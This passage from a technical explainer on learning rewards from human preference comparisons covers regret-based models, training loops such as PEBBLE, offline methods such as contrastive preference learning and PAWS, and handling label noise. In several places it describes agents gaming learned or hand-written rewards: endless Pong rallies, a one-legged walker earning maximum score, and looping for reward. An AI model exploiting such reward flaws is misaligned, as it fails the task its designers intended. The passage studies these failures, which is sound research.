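| Turning onto the detour, or onto the shortcut | 50% | 88% |
| Driving along the detour, or across the wet stretch | 98% | 50% |
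| Whole trip by the detour, or by the shortcut | 88% | 88% |

By the regret measure, the cart's mistake is turning onto the shortcut. Once it is there, crossing the water is the best option left, so a clip of the crossing has no regret. The models always agree on whole trips that start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, so the penalty of 4 does not depend on which model is right. If the engineers had got the same 88 answers from short clips of the wet stretch and the detour, the standard fit would have given a penalty of 2, because both clips cover the same distance. A few dozen answers to each of the first two questions in the table would show which model better describes the supervisors.

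### The delivery-van experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On a ten-by-ten grid, a van had to reach a destination worth $50 and avoid sheep, which cost $50 to hit. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and some squares added or subtracted a dollar. Participants learned these values by reading instructions and driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. Bad driving was easy to recognise but the best route was hard to work out, which put the regret model at some disadvantage.

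The team removed people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, along with all "can't tell" answers, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because the team had set the rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted for every pair. They fitted only a scaling factor and measured the loss on held-out answers. Guessing has a loss of 0.69, which corresponds to giving people's actual answers an average probability of roughly 50%. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 (roughly 54%) and the regret model 0.57 (roughly 57%). The regret model predicted better, but neither model explained most of the variation in the answers.

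A separate test compared only pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the route that left the van in a better position relative to its start, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This is the study's most direct evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a clip.

The team also used the answers to learn reward functions and calculated the best policy for each one. With about 180 or more comparisons, the regret model and the partial-return model both always produced nearly optimal policies, though the average return was almost always higher with the regret model. With between 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret model produced nearly optimal policies more often. The team had chosen some of the pairs to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, the partial-return model led to policies worse than moving at random.

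These results come from one small grid, a reward with a few weights, and participants who had just learned the correct values. They support the regret model as a description of how people judge short routes with a known goal, but supervisors judging a real cart have to work out for themselves how much a wet floor matters.

### Which model can recover the best policy

Knox and colleagues also proved that if people judge by regret, fitting the regret model to unlimited answers covering every possible pair of segments recovers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, so they rank highest. These segments show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the optimal policies. Adding a constant to the reward now changes the ranking whenever it changes which actions are best.

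The partial-return model has no such guarantee. It can fail when answers contain no mistakes, when runs vary in length, or when each segment is a single step and the discount factor is unknown. The discount factor does not affect the return of a single step, so comparisons between single steps cannot determine it.

The theorem covers the optimal policies in the environment where people gave their answers. It does not guarantee that the fit will recover the true reward, so the cart could still choose badly if someone rearranged the warehouse. It also does not show how many answers an engineer needs. To study that, the team simulated people who followed each model exactly in 100 random grid worlds. Fitting the regret model produced nearly optimal policies more often at every number of comparisons they tried, with or without mistakes in the answers.

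### Mistaking an advantage function for a reward

If people judge by regret, the standard fit still produces a function that predicts their answers, but the function is not a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that it approximates the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. This is the negated regret of a single step, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other.

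For the cart, with a penalty of 4, the optimal advantage is −2 for turning onto the shortcut and 0 for each metre across the wet floor. An engineer who mistook this advantage function for a reward function would conclude that supervisors did not mind the cart crossing the wet floor.

An agent trained on the exact advantage function would still behave correctly. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so the best possible return is also 0, and the agent achieves it by always taking the best action. The agent can even learn faster than with the true reward, because the advantage function scores each decision immediately. In 100 grid worlds, agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons than from the true reward. However, the agent doesn't need this training, since it could choose the action with the highest advantage in each state.

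A fitted reward function contains errors, and the fit determines it only up to an added constant. If some loop through the environment has a positive total reward, an agent can repeat it forever and never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the run, even in tasks where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared training on the fitted function with directly choosing the action with the highest advantage, in 1,080 runs. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which method did better. Both methods were nearly optimal in the other two.

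They reduced the problem by treating a finished run as though it continued in a final state with a reward of 0, and including segments from this state in the comparisons. This moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude that assuming partial return is usually less harmful than it looks, which may explain why it works in practice. They also warn that the assumption often gives an agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a run.

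### The case for keeping partial return

The standard fit is much simpler to compute than one based on regret. The regret of a segment depends on the best policy, which changes whenever the software adjusts the reward, so an exact fit would require solving the reinforcement learning problem again after each adjustment. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance and using them to estimate the best achievable return. This worked in a grid world with a simple reward, but complex tasks would require a good approximation of the best policy for every reward the software tried.

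The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best decision. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know the optimal policy and so cannot judge how far the agent fell short of it. Their method instead assumes that people add up the rewards in a clip and estimate how well the agent will do if it carries on in the same way. This would still explain why people prefer a clip of an agent moving towards its goal. The method trains a policy without a reward model and was tested only with simulated answers, so the results do not show whether people judge clips this way.

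Marklund and Van Roy made a similar proposal in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). They score a clip by its partial return plus the person's own estimate of the return that will follow its final state. Because this estimate can be wrong, the model can separate what people want from what they believe will happen. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score in a logistic formula like the Bradley–Terry model.

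In language models, interpreting the score as a reward or as an advantage often makes no practical difference. Developers typically treat each reply as a single step and train the model to produce the highest-scoring reply. According to Knox and colleagues, the code is the same under either interpretation, but the advantage interpretation removes the need to assume that later turns in a conversation don't matter.

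### Changing how people answer

Engineers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery-van game. In an experiment with about 40 people in each group, displaying each route's partial return or regret moved people's answers towards the corresponding model. Displaying these values requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment only shows that people can be influenced.

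Teaching people to calculate either quantity also worked, with ten people in each group. In a new game about a spaceship, people who had learned to use partial return kept using it, but training in regret did not detectably change how closely answers followed the regret model. The team suspects that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Even so, the regret model described untrained people in the new game better than the partial-return model described people trained to follow it. This supports the 2022 finding in a second setting, although both games were grid worlds and the research teams overlapped.

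Changing the question is simpler. Each group of nine people answered one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes brought answers slightly but significantly closer to partial return. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on how closely answers matched regret, perhaps because people were already judging largely that way. Learned rewards led to nearly optimal policies more often with either of the last two questions, as long as the fit used the matching model. Although people trained to use partial return followed it more closely, the rewards learned from their answers were worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. The team attributes this to the limits on what partial return can identify.

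*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories instead, arguing that labels based on the partial return of short segments do not match human judgement. The paper acknowledges that this makes it harder to work out which steps made one trajectory better. Whole trips also take much longer to watch. With the cart moving at one metre per second, 100 pairs shown side by side would take about 2.8 hours, compared with ten minutes for 100 pairs of six-second clips.

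## Training the agent on the learned reward

Once a reward has been fitted, the agent can train on it with ordinary reinforcement learning. But people usually continue answering questions during training, so the reward keeps changing.

### The 2017 training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, the current reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
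2. Software picks pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Software refits the reward model to the person's answers.

The agent trains on the latest reward model while people are still answering comparisons and the software is fitting the next model. It switches to the new model when that one is ready. On Atari, the software refitted the model to only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that answers about the agent's current play would carry enough weight.

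People see very little of the agent's experience. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and the 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips people saw contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.6% of the total.

### Why a changing reward is a difficulty

Suppose an early reward model gives the cart a penalty of only 1 for crossing the wet stretch. The shortcut then has a return of 11 and the detour 10, so the agent learns to take the shortcut. Later answers raise the penalty to 4, which lowers the shortcut's return to 8. If the agent now takes the shortcut on 99 trips out of 100, it will be slow to discover that the detour is now better.

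Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots, because these work well when rewards change. The algorithms run the current policy, make the actions that led to high returns more likely, and then discard the runs, so scores from an old reward model don't remain in the training data.

TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy and relies on this limit to keep the agent trying alternatives. That may not be enough when the reward changes, so the team adjusted the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for less predictable actions. They left the algorithms' other settings at values that worked for ordinary rewards. On Atari, they also trained the reward model on the first comparisons before the agent began learning, because an untrained reward model could push the agent into a bad policy that it never recovered from.

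Refitting can also change the scale of the reward. If every reward doubles, the best policy stays the same, but many algorithms will make larger updates and the entropy bonus will matter less. The team's normalisation of the rewards prevents this, but when the new reward favours a different route, as in the cart example, the agent still has to try that route and learn again.

### Results on robots and Atari games

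With 700 human comparisons per task, the agent performed nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as it did when trained on the true reward. Training on a learned reward was less stable, and human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as perfect simulated ones. With 1,400 simulated answers, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success.

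The results on seven Atari games were mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 simulated answers matched or nearly matched training on the game's score. On Seaquest and Qbert, training on simulated answers eventually came close but took longer. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it never caught up, although the agent improved a lot. With 5,500 human answers, the agent usually did about as well as with simulated ones or slightly worse. The exception was the driving game Enduro, where the agent trained on human answers played better than one trained on the real score with A3C, a closely related algorithm to A2C. An agent that tries random moves seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

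Each result with human answers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robot tasks. These results showed that the method could work with deep neural networks, but they are a weak basis for predicting how many answers a new task will need.

The researchers also taught agents behaviours that had no existing reward. Besides the robot that learned backflips from 900 comparisons, another learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The team judged these behaviours from videos because there was no true reward to measure them against.

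To test whether the three processes need to run together, the team collected all the comparisons at the start (700 simulated answers on the robot tasks and 5,000 on Atari) and then trained the agent on a fixed reward model. The results were poor. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips hadn't covered, where the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

The endless rallies in Pong came from this experiment. An untrained player often misses the ball and rarely scores, so its clips probably contain much more information about losing points than about winning them. An agent that keeps returning the ball does well on a reward that mainly penalises misses. If people had still been comparing clips, they could have preferred one with a winning shot to one with another rally.

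### Reusing old experience

Policy-gradient algorithms need a lot of new experience because they discard each batch after using it. Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. This is more efficient, but each stored reward comes from the reward model that was current when the step was stored.

For the cart, suppose the buffer holds 1,000 trips by the shortcut, 800 recorded when the penalty was 1 and 200 after it rose to 4. Their average return is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.4, still higher than the detour's 10. An agent that learned from these records would keep taking the shortcut, although the detour has the higher return under the current reward.

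*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating every stored reward each time the reward model changes. All 1,000 trips then have a return of 8. This relabelling needs no human time, because the buffer already contains the observations and actions the new model has to score.

PEBBLE also changes the agent's first 10,000 steps, before anyone answers a question, by giving it a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this bonus, the first clips would show mostly random movement, which is hard to judge. The software then selects pairs of clips for which the reward model predicts a chance close to 50% that a person will prefer the first clip. It would rank a pair first if three reward models gave predictions of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, whereas the 2017 procedure would rank that pair last because the models agree.

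With 1,400 simulated answers, PEBBLE matched the same off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. The team also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer policy-gradient algorithm, but even with at least as many answers, it did not match that algorithm trained on the true reward. On a four-legged robot, relabelling alone improved PEBBLE's performance greatly, and the exploration phase improved it further. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks.

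The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with 50 of their own comparisons, while a backflip in 2017 took 900. These figures are only roughly comparable because nobody scored the two backflips on a common scale. The researchers also found that a simulated walker could earn the maximum score from its benchmark's hand-written reward while using only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs.

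### Training from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the agent cannot collect new experience. The warehouse might have a year of recorded trips but no cart to spare for experiments, or its operators might not want a half-trained cart driving near people. In this setting, called offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of trajectories and comparisons between some of their segments. The usual procedure is to fit a reward to the comparisons, use it to score every recorded step, and train a policy on the scored records.

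The agent never finds out what happens when it does something new. If the reward model overrates an action that no recorded trip contains, no new clip will show a supervisor the mistake. Offline algorithms therefore try to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so the records have to include good behaviour. If every recorded trip used the shortcut, no number of comparisons between them would teach the cart to take the detour.

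Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, do most of the learning before using any comparisons. Their software learns from the unlabelled trajectories which states the agent is likely to visit after each action. It also learns a family of policies, each suited to a different reward and identified by a vector (a list of numbers). The software represents segments as vectors too. It then uses the comparisons to search for a policy whose vector is closer to those of the preferred segments than to those of the rejected ones, while fine-tuning the whole system.

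With 2,000 simulated comparisons per task, this method averaged a return of 847 on four tasks with a four-legged robot, compared with 631 for the best of five earlier offline methods. On four running tasks it averaged 622, compared with 313. A version that kept a fitted reward model averaged 714 on the four-legged robot tasks and 537 on the running tasks. On the running tasks, therefore, most of the gain came from learning about the environment in advance, and the rest came from dropping the reward model.

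The method did badly where the recorded data were thin. In one navigation task, the recorded trajectories seldom reached the corner where the goal lay, and the method's return was 6, compared with 78 for the best earlier method. With human comparisons, it scored higher than an earlier method on one robot-hand dataset (89 against 75), lower on another (70 against 76), and about the same as the best alternative on a button-pressing task.

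### Contrastive preference learning

Fixed-dataset methods that fit a reward use it only to train a policy. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) learns the policy directly, without fitting a reward. It starts from the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which people prefer the segment with the higher total advantage.

The method assumes that the best policy balances return against randomness, with a number $\alpha$ that sets how much randomness is worth. For such a policy, the advantage of an action depends only on how likely the policy is to choose it:

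$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

The software can therefore replace the unknown advantages in the regret model with the log-probabilities of the policy it is training. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first segment becomes

$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L^1-L^2)}},\qquad L^i=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\ln\pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)$$

The software adjusts the policy to minimise the same cross-entropy loss used in the standard reward fit. This is ordinary supervised learning on recorded segments, with no trial and error.

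Suppose the supervisors compare clips of the cart turning onto the detour with clips of it turning onto the shortcut, and prefer the detour 88 times out of 100. With $\alpha$ = 1 and no discounting, the fitted policy takes the detour with probability 0.88 and the shortcut with probability 0.12. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the shortcut's probability falls to 0.018. If the supervisors always chose the detour, that probability would fall towards zero. The policy would still be usable, although unanimous answers gave the fitted penalty no upper limit.

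With learned rewards, the fit could add an arbitrary constant to every score. That problem can't occur here because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited answers from people who follow the regret model. With limited answers, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody recorded. To discourage these, the researchers multiply the rejected segment's total, $L$, by a number between 0 and 1, which lowers the loss for policies that give more probability to recorded actions.

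The main tests compared contrastive preference learning with P-IQL, which learns a reward for each step and then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. They used six robot-arm tasks, with recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. With numerical readings of the robot's state as input, contrastive preference learning beat P-IQL on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it won on four tasks when the software had compared every pair of segments, but the methods were about equal when there was only one comparison for every two segments. Training from images took 10.2 hours and 2.1 million parameters with contrastive preference learning, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters with P-IQL.

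The simulated judges in these tests followed the regret model that the method assumes. The results with real human answers were less clear. On one dataset for a simulated hopper, contrastive preference learning scored 109 and P-IQL 89, but on one for a walker it scored 48 and P-IQL 72. The team suspects that the answers for the walker did not fit the regret model, because one person gave them all, following rules planned in advance. Even without a reward model, the method still had to generalise from only 100 or 500 human answers per dataset, so the team first trained a separate model to predict people's choices and used it to label many more pairs.

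*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this method to learn safe policies from a fixed dataset.

### PAWS and the mismatch between segments and steps

Comparisons between segments give information about each segment's total score, but most methods then use the scores of individual steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch makes training unreliable, because many different combinations of step scores add up to the same total.

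If a whole trip by the shortcut has a total advantage of −2 compared with the detour, the software could assign the −2 to the turn onto the shortcut or to the last metre of wet floor. Both would fit the supervisors' whole-trip comparisons equally well. But if the −2 went to the last metre, the turn onto the shortcut would score 0, the same as the turn onto the detour, and an algorithm that judged each action by its own score would not prefer either turn.

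PAWS learns an advantage function $\hat A$ from comparisons but uses only its total over a segment. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded segments, giving more weight to those with higher totals. The policy maximises

$$\sum_{\sigma}e^{\hat A(\sigma)/\eta}\sum_{(s,a)\in\sigma}\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\hat A(\sigma)$ is the segment's total advantage and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best segments. With $\eta$ = 1, the actions in a detour trip with a total of 0 have a weight of 1, and those in a shortcut trip with a total of −2 have a weight of 0.135. If the records contain equal numbers of both, the policy will take the shortcut about 12% of the time. If they contain nine shortcut trips for every detour, it will take the shortcut 55% of the time unless the engineers reduce $\eta$. PAWS sets $\eta$ automatically so that a chosen share of the data has a meaningful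 influence, such as 10%.

The table shows average success rates on ten robot-arm tasks with simulated comparisons.

| Method | Success with 50 comparisons | Success with 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded behaviour | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer, which fits a reward using a larger model | 50.1% | 73.5% |
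| PAWS, with the same type of model | 51.6% | 78.2% |

PAWS beat the next best method by 4.7 percentage points with 500 comparisons, but by only 1.5 points with 50. With 50 comparisons, contrastive preference learning did worse than ignoring the comparisons and copying everything.

Taranovic and colleagues tested their argument by weighting each step by its own advantage instead of the segment's total. With 500 comparisons, success fell from 78% to 63% with the larger model and from 78% to 67% with a simpler one. This is good evidence against using fitted advantages one step at a time, but weaker evidence against learned rewards in general, because ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards that follow an action. A cart trained that way could still learn to avoid the turn if the penalty fell on the last wet metre, since the turn leads there.

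The result also depends on the data. Each recording came from one of four policies of different skill, so segments tended to be good or bad throughout. PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, and the team acknowledges that this works less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions, as in a careful trip with one bad turn.

Ten people each made 50 comparisons on two tasks. PAWS reached 57% on pressing a button and 82% on opening a door, compared with 55% and 77% for Preference Transformer. The difference on the button task was well within the margin of error.

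### SP3O

Assmus and colleagues also train a policy without a reward model, but SP3O collects new experience and new answers throughout training. It estimates how much better one segment is than another by asking about the same pair many times. If $p$ is the share of answers that favour the first segment, the estimated difference in return is

$$D=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For example, if 44 out of 50 answers favour the detour, the estimated difference is about 2 points. This difference includes people's estimate of how well the agent will do after the clip ends, as in the team's preference model.

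The software then adjusts the policy to increase the average over all pairs of

$$D\prod_{k}\frac{\pi(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the clips and $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ is the policy just before the current update. When $D$ is positive, this makes the actions in the first segment more likely, and when it is negative, less likely. The ratios correct for the fact that the policy has changed since it produced the clips. The software also limits how much each ratio can contribute, which prevents very large updates. After several updates, the agent produces new clips and the questions begin again.

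Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that have no reward model, on three simulated robots. In the longest runs, SP3O did better than all three alternatives on every robot with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. The best length depended on how much the judges could watch. Short segments rely heavily on people's guesses about what happens next, while long ones give them fewer pairs to compare in the same viewing time. When used to reduce toxic text from a language model, SP3O did about as well as one of the two alternatives on short texts and reached low toxicity faster than both on longer ones.

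SP3O needed far more answers than people could provide. The simulated judge evaluated each pair 50 times. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, the published settings imply about 11 million answers over 100 policy updates. The researchers accept that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using written rules or another AI system as the judge. They did not compare it with a method that learns a reward, so their results do not show whether avoiding the reward model is worth the extra answers.

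### When a separate reward is worth having

A separate reward model is most useful when the agent can keep collecting experience but people's time is limited. After training on a few hundred answers, the model can score millions of new steps and relabel old ones. Contrastive preference learning and PAWS avoid this stage by learning from recorded segments, and SP3O avoids it by asking far more questions.

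Engineers can also reuse a reward when circumstances change. If the warehouse moves its loading bay, a penalty for wet floor still applies, and the cart can train on it again. However, a policy that learned to turn left at a particular junction may be useless. Learned advantages have the same weakness, because they depend on which routes are available. Reuse works only if the reward captures what people objected to, so engineers should compare a few trips in the new layout before relying on the reward.

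Keeping the reward separate also lets the engineers inspect it. They can compare its scores for the same stretch of floor when wet and when dry, or look for a loop the agent could repeat to earn points forever. But Taranovic and colleagues argue that a reward can rank whole clips correctly while penalizing the wrong step, so it is safer to check totals over clips as well as individual scores, and to include clips that start and end at different points.

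A separate reward is less useful when the task and dataset are fixed and the engineers need only one policy. In that case, contrastive preference learning is a reasonable first choice if they have many comparisons and little computing power. PAWS has better results with few comparisons, provided that the quality of behaviour is fairly steady within each segment. Before using either method, the engineers should check that it beats a policy that copies the recorded behaviour. With 50 comparisons, contrastive preference learning did not beat such a policy on average.

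The cart's engineers have good reasons to learn a reward, because they already have points for deliveries and distance, the cart will keep driving, and the layout may change. They can still use the same 810 usable comparisons to train a second policy directly. If the two policies choose different routes at a junction, that junction is a good one to ask the supervisors more questions about.

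## Finding and handling label noise

The cart's supervisors chose the shortcut in 12 of 100 comparisons. Some of those answers may have been mistakes and others honest opinions, but the standard fit treats them alike. Label noise is feedback that differs from the judgment the person would give with full information and attention. The damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

### Where wrong labels come from

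| Source | Example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A tired supervisor clicks on the wrong clip | Random |
| Near-ties | Two dry trips differ by three metres | Random, but mostly on close pairs |
| Short-sighted judgement | A small skid at the end of a clip outweighs a bigger one at the start | Systematic |
| Things the clip does not show | The floor is too dark for anyone to see the water | Systematic |
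| Misleading features | A rattling load makes a safe trip look dangerous | Systematic |
| Real disagreement | One supervisor cares more about speed than the others do | Systematic for each person, but can look random when engineers pool the answers |

People who really disagree may each be reporting their own view correctly, so their disagreement is not strictly noise. But a single reward function still can't satisfy them all.

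Random slips move the share of answers favouring each option towards 50%, but not past it unless people are wrong more than half the time. Suppose every supervisor prefers the detour but clicks on the wrong clip 20% of the time. The detour then gets 80% of the answers, and the fitted penalty for crossing the water is 3.4. Any penalty above 2 makes the detour the better route, so the cart still behaves correctly. However, slips like these can make an absolute rule look like a finite penalty that enough reward could outweigh.

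Systematic errors can change which route the learned reward favours. If supervisors can't see the water, the shortcut looks like a dry route that is 20 metres shorter, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will choose it 88% of the time. If a quarter of the clips hide the water, the share of choices favouring the detour falls from 88% to 69%, and the fitted penalty falls from 4 to 2.8. If half the clips hide it, the share falls to 50% and the penalty to 2, so the cart has no reason to prefer the detour. Collecting more answers of the same kind makes the engineers more confident in the wrong penalty without correcting it.

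### Simulated teachers

Testing an algorithm on real people is slow, so researchers usually have software answer the questions using the true reward. Most early tests used a perfect teacher, which always picks the segment with the higher true return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with teachers that make mistakes. Their software produces each answer in four steps:

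1. Skip the pair if even the better segment has a true return below a set threshold.
2. Answer "equal" if the two returns differ by less than a second threshold.
3. Otherwise, choose the first segment with the probability given by the formula below.
4. Reverse the choice with probability $\epsilon$.

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G^1-G^2)}},\qquad G^i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s^i_t,a^i_t)$$

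The teacher picks the better segment more reliably as $\beta$ increases, from choosing at random when $\beta = 0$ to always choosing correctly in the limit $\beta \to \infty$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, earlier steps count for less, which imitates a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip.

Each imperfect teacher differs from the perfect one in one setting. "Stoc" has $\beta$ = 1, so it makes most of its errors on close pairs. "Mistake" reverses 10% of its answers at random. "Skip" and "Equal" use the thresholds in steps 1 and 2. "Myopic" has $\gamma$ = 0.9, which gives the first step of a six-step clip a weight of 0.59. If one clip loses 4 points in its first step and another loses 3 points in its last, this teacher counts the losses as 2.4 and 3, so it prefers the worse clip every time it sees the pair.

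Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, "Skip" and "Equal" teachers, but often did badly with "Mistake" and "Stoc", which give wrong answers. On the four-legged robot, the "Skip" and "Equal" teachers led to better results than the perfect one, possibly because a perfect teacher has to pick one clip even when the two are almost the same.

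Results with teachers who make no labeling errors tend to overstate how well a method will work with people. PEBBLE performed as well as training on the true reward when its labels contained no errors. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) later tested PEBBLE on a simulated walker with some labels randomly reversed. Its average return was 864 with 10% of labels reversed, 563 with 20% and 127 with 40%.

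B-Pref's teachers are still simpler than people. Each has only one flaw, and apart from the myopic teacher's focus on recent steps, nothing in a clip can mislead them.

### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to assume a fixed rate of random answers when fitting the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did with 10%. This treats every pair as equally likely to get a wrong label. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a related technique that counts each answer as slightly less than certain, and found that it did not help with wrong labels.

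**Repeated labels.** Engineers can also ask several people about the same pair and keep the majority answer. If three judges each have a 20% chance of error and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104$$

The error falls from 20% to 10.4%, at three times the labelling cost. With five judges it falls to 5.8%.

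This gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If dark floors mislead all three on the same 20% of pairs, the majority is also wrong on 20% of pairs. If a shared feature misleads every judge on only 10% of pairs, and independent mistakes bring each judge's total error to 20%, a majority of three is wrong on 13.1% of pairs. Adding more judges could not bring that error below 10%.

Shared mistakes also make judges look more reliable than they are. Three judges who each mislabel 20% of pairs are unanimous on only 52% of pairs if their errors are independent, but on every pair if they all mislabel the same ones.

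**Filtering by loss.** Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, use the reward model to find bad labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that the model still predicts badly is more likely to be wrong. To set a cut-off, suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so it gives a reversed answer a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. The loss on a reversed label is therefore at least

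$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

For example, if $\rho$ is 0.2, every reversed label has a loss of at least 1.7. RIME sets $\rho$ to the highest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update. Correct labels can also have high losses when the agent starts doing something new, so RIME raises the cut-off by a margin based on how much the losses vary, and reduces this margin over time. It keeps labels whose loss is below the cut-off, reverses those above a second, higher cut-off, and ignores the rest.

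The filter works only if the reward model is already mostly right, so RIME starts training the model before any labels arrive. The model learns to predict the bonus that PEBBLE gives the agent for exploring, although this bonus may have little to do with what people want. Cheng and colleagues found that this early training also reduced a drop in performance when the agent switched from exploring to learning from labels.

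RIME also assumes that the errors don't form a pattern the model can learn. If most supervisors miss the water on dark floors, the reward model will learn to favour the shortcut there. The answers from the few supervisors who notice the water will then have the highest loss, and RIME may discard or reverse those answers. It could do the same to answers that reflect a minority opinion.

**Similarity-based rewards.** *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) presents SARA, a method that learns from sets of segments instead of individual pairs. It puts all the preferred segments in one set and all the rejected ones in another, with tied segments in both. It trains a neural network to represent random groups of preferred segments as vectors that are similar to each other and different from those for groups of rejected segments. The reward at each step is the similarity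 between the agent's trajectory so far and the vector for the whole preferred set.

The team tested SARA on existing recordings and human labels for two simulated robots and a robot arm in a kitchen, and reversed some labels at random. The table shows average scores over the six datasets. The second row is a version of Preference Transformer that drops up to 30% of the labels, those with the highest loss.

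| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Preference Transformer, dropping high-loss labels | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO, which has no reward model | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |

SARA's average barely changed until 40% of the labels were reversed. Dropping high-loss labels helped at error rates of 20% and 40% but hurt at lower rates, for an average gain of 0.6 points. SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate. The team reports that this advantage is statistically significant, but its test treats the 24 results as independent even though each dataset appears four times.

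Separating the pairs also loses information. A clip of the cart skidding through water goes into the preferred set if the supervisor preferred it to a clip of a collision. SARA relies on such cases being rare enough that the preferred clips have something good in common. If supervisors consistently prefer clips with a misleading feature, the preferred set will share that feature and SARA will reward the agent for it.

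### When errors depend on what the clip contains

The main tests of RIME and SARA used randomly reversed labels. Li and colleagues tested RIME with feature-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends on the content of the two clips. They reversed between 10% and 40% of a perfect teacher's labels, using several rules to choose which ones. One rule favoured pairs of similar clips. Another favoured pairs in which the robot used much more joint force in one clip than in the other. A third chose pairs for which the reward model predicted almost equal returns, and further rules combined these criteria.

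The table shows average returns on a running task for RIME and for PEBBLE, the method it builds on. PEBBLE has no filter.

| Labels reversed | RIME, 10% | PEBBLE, 10% | RIME, 40% | PEBBLE, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 652 | 635 | 309 | 234 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 435 | 270 | 231 |
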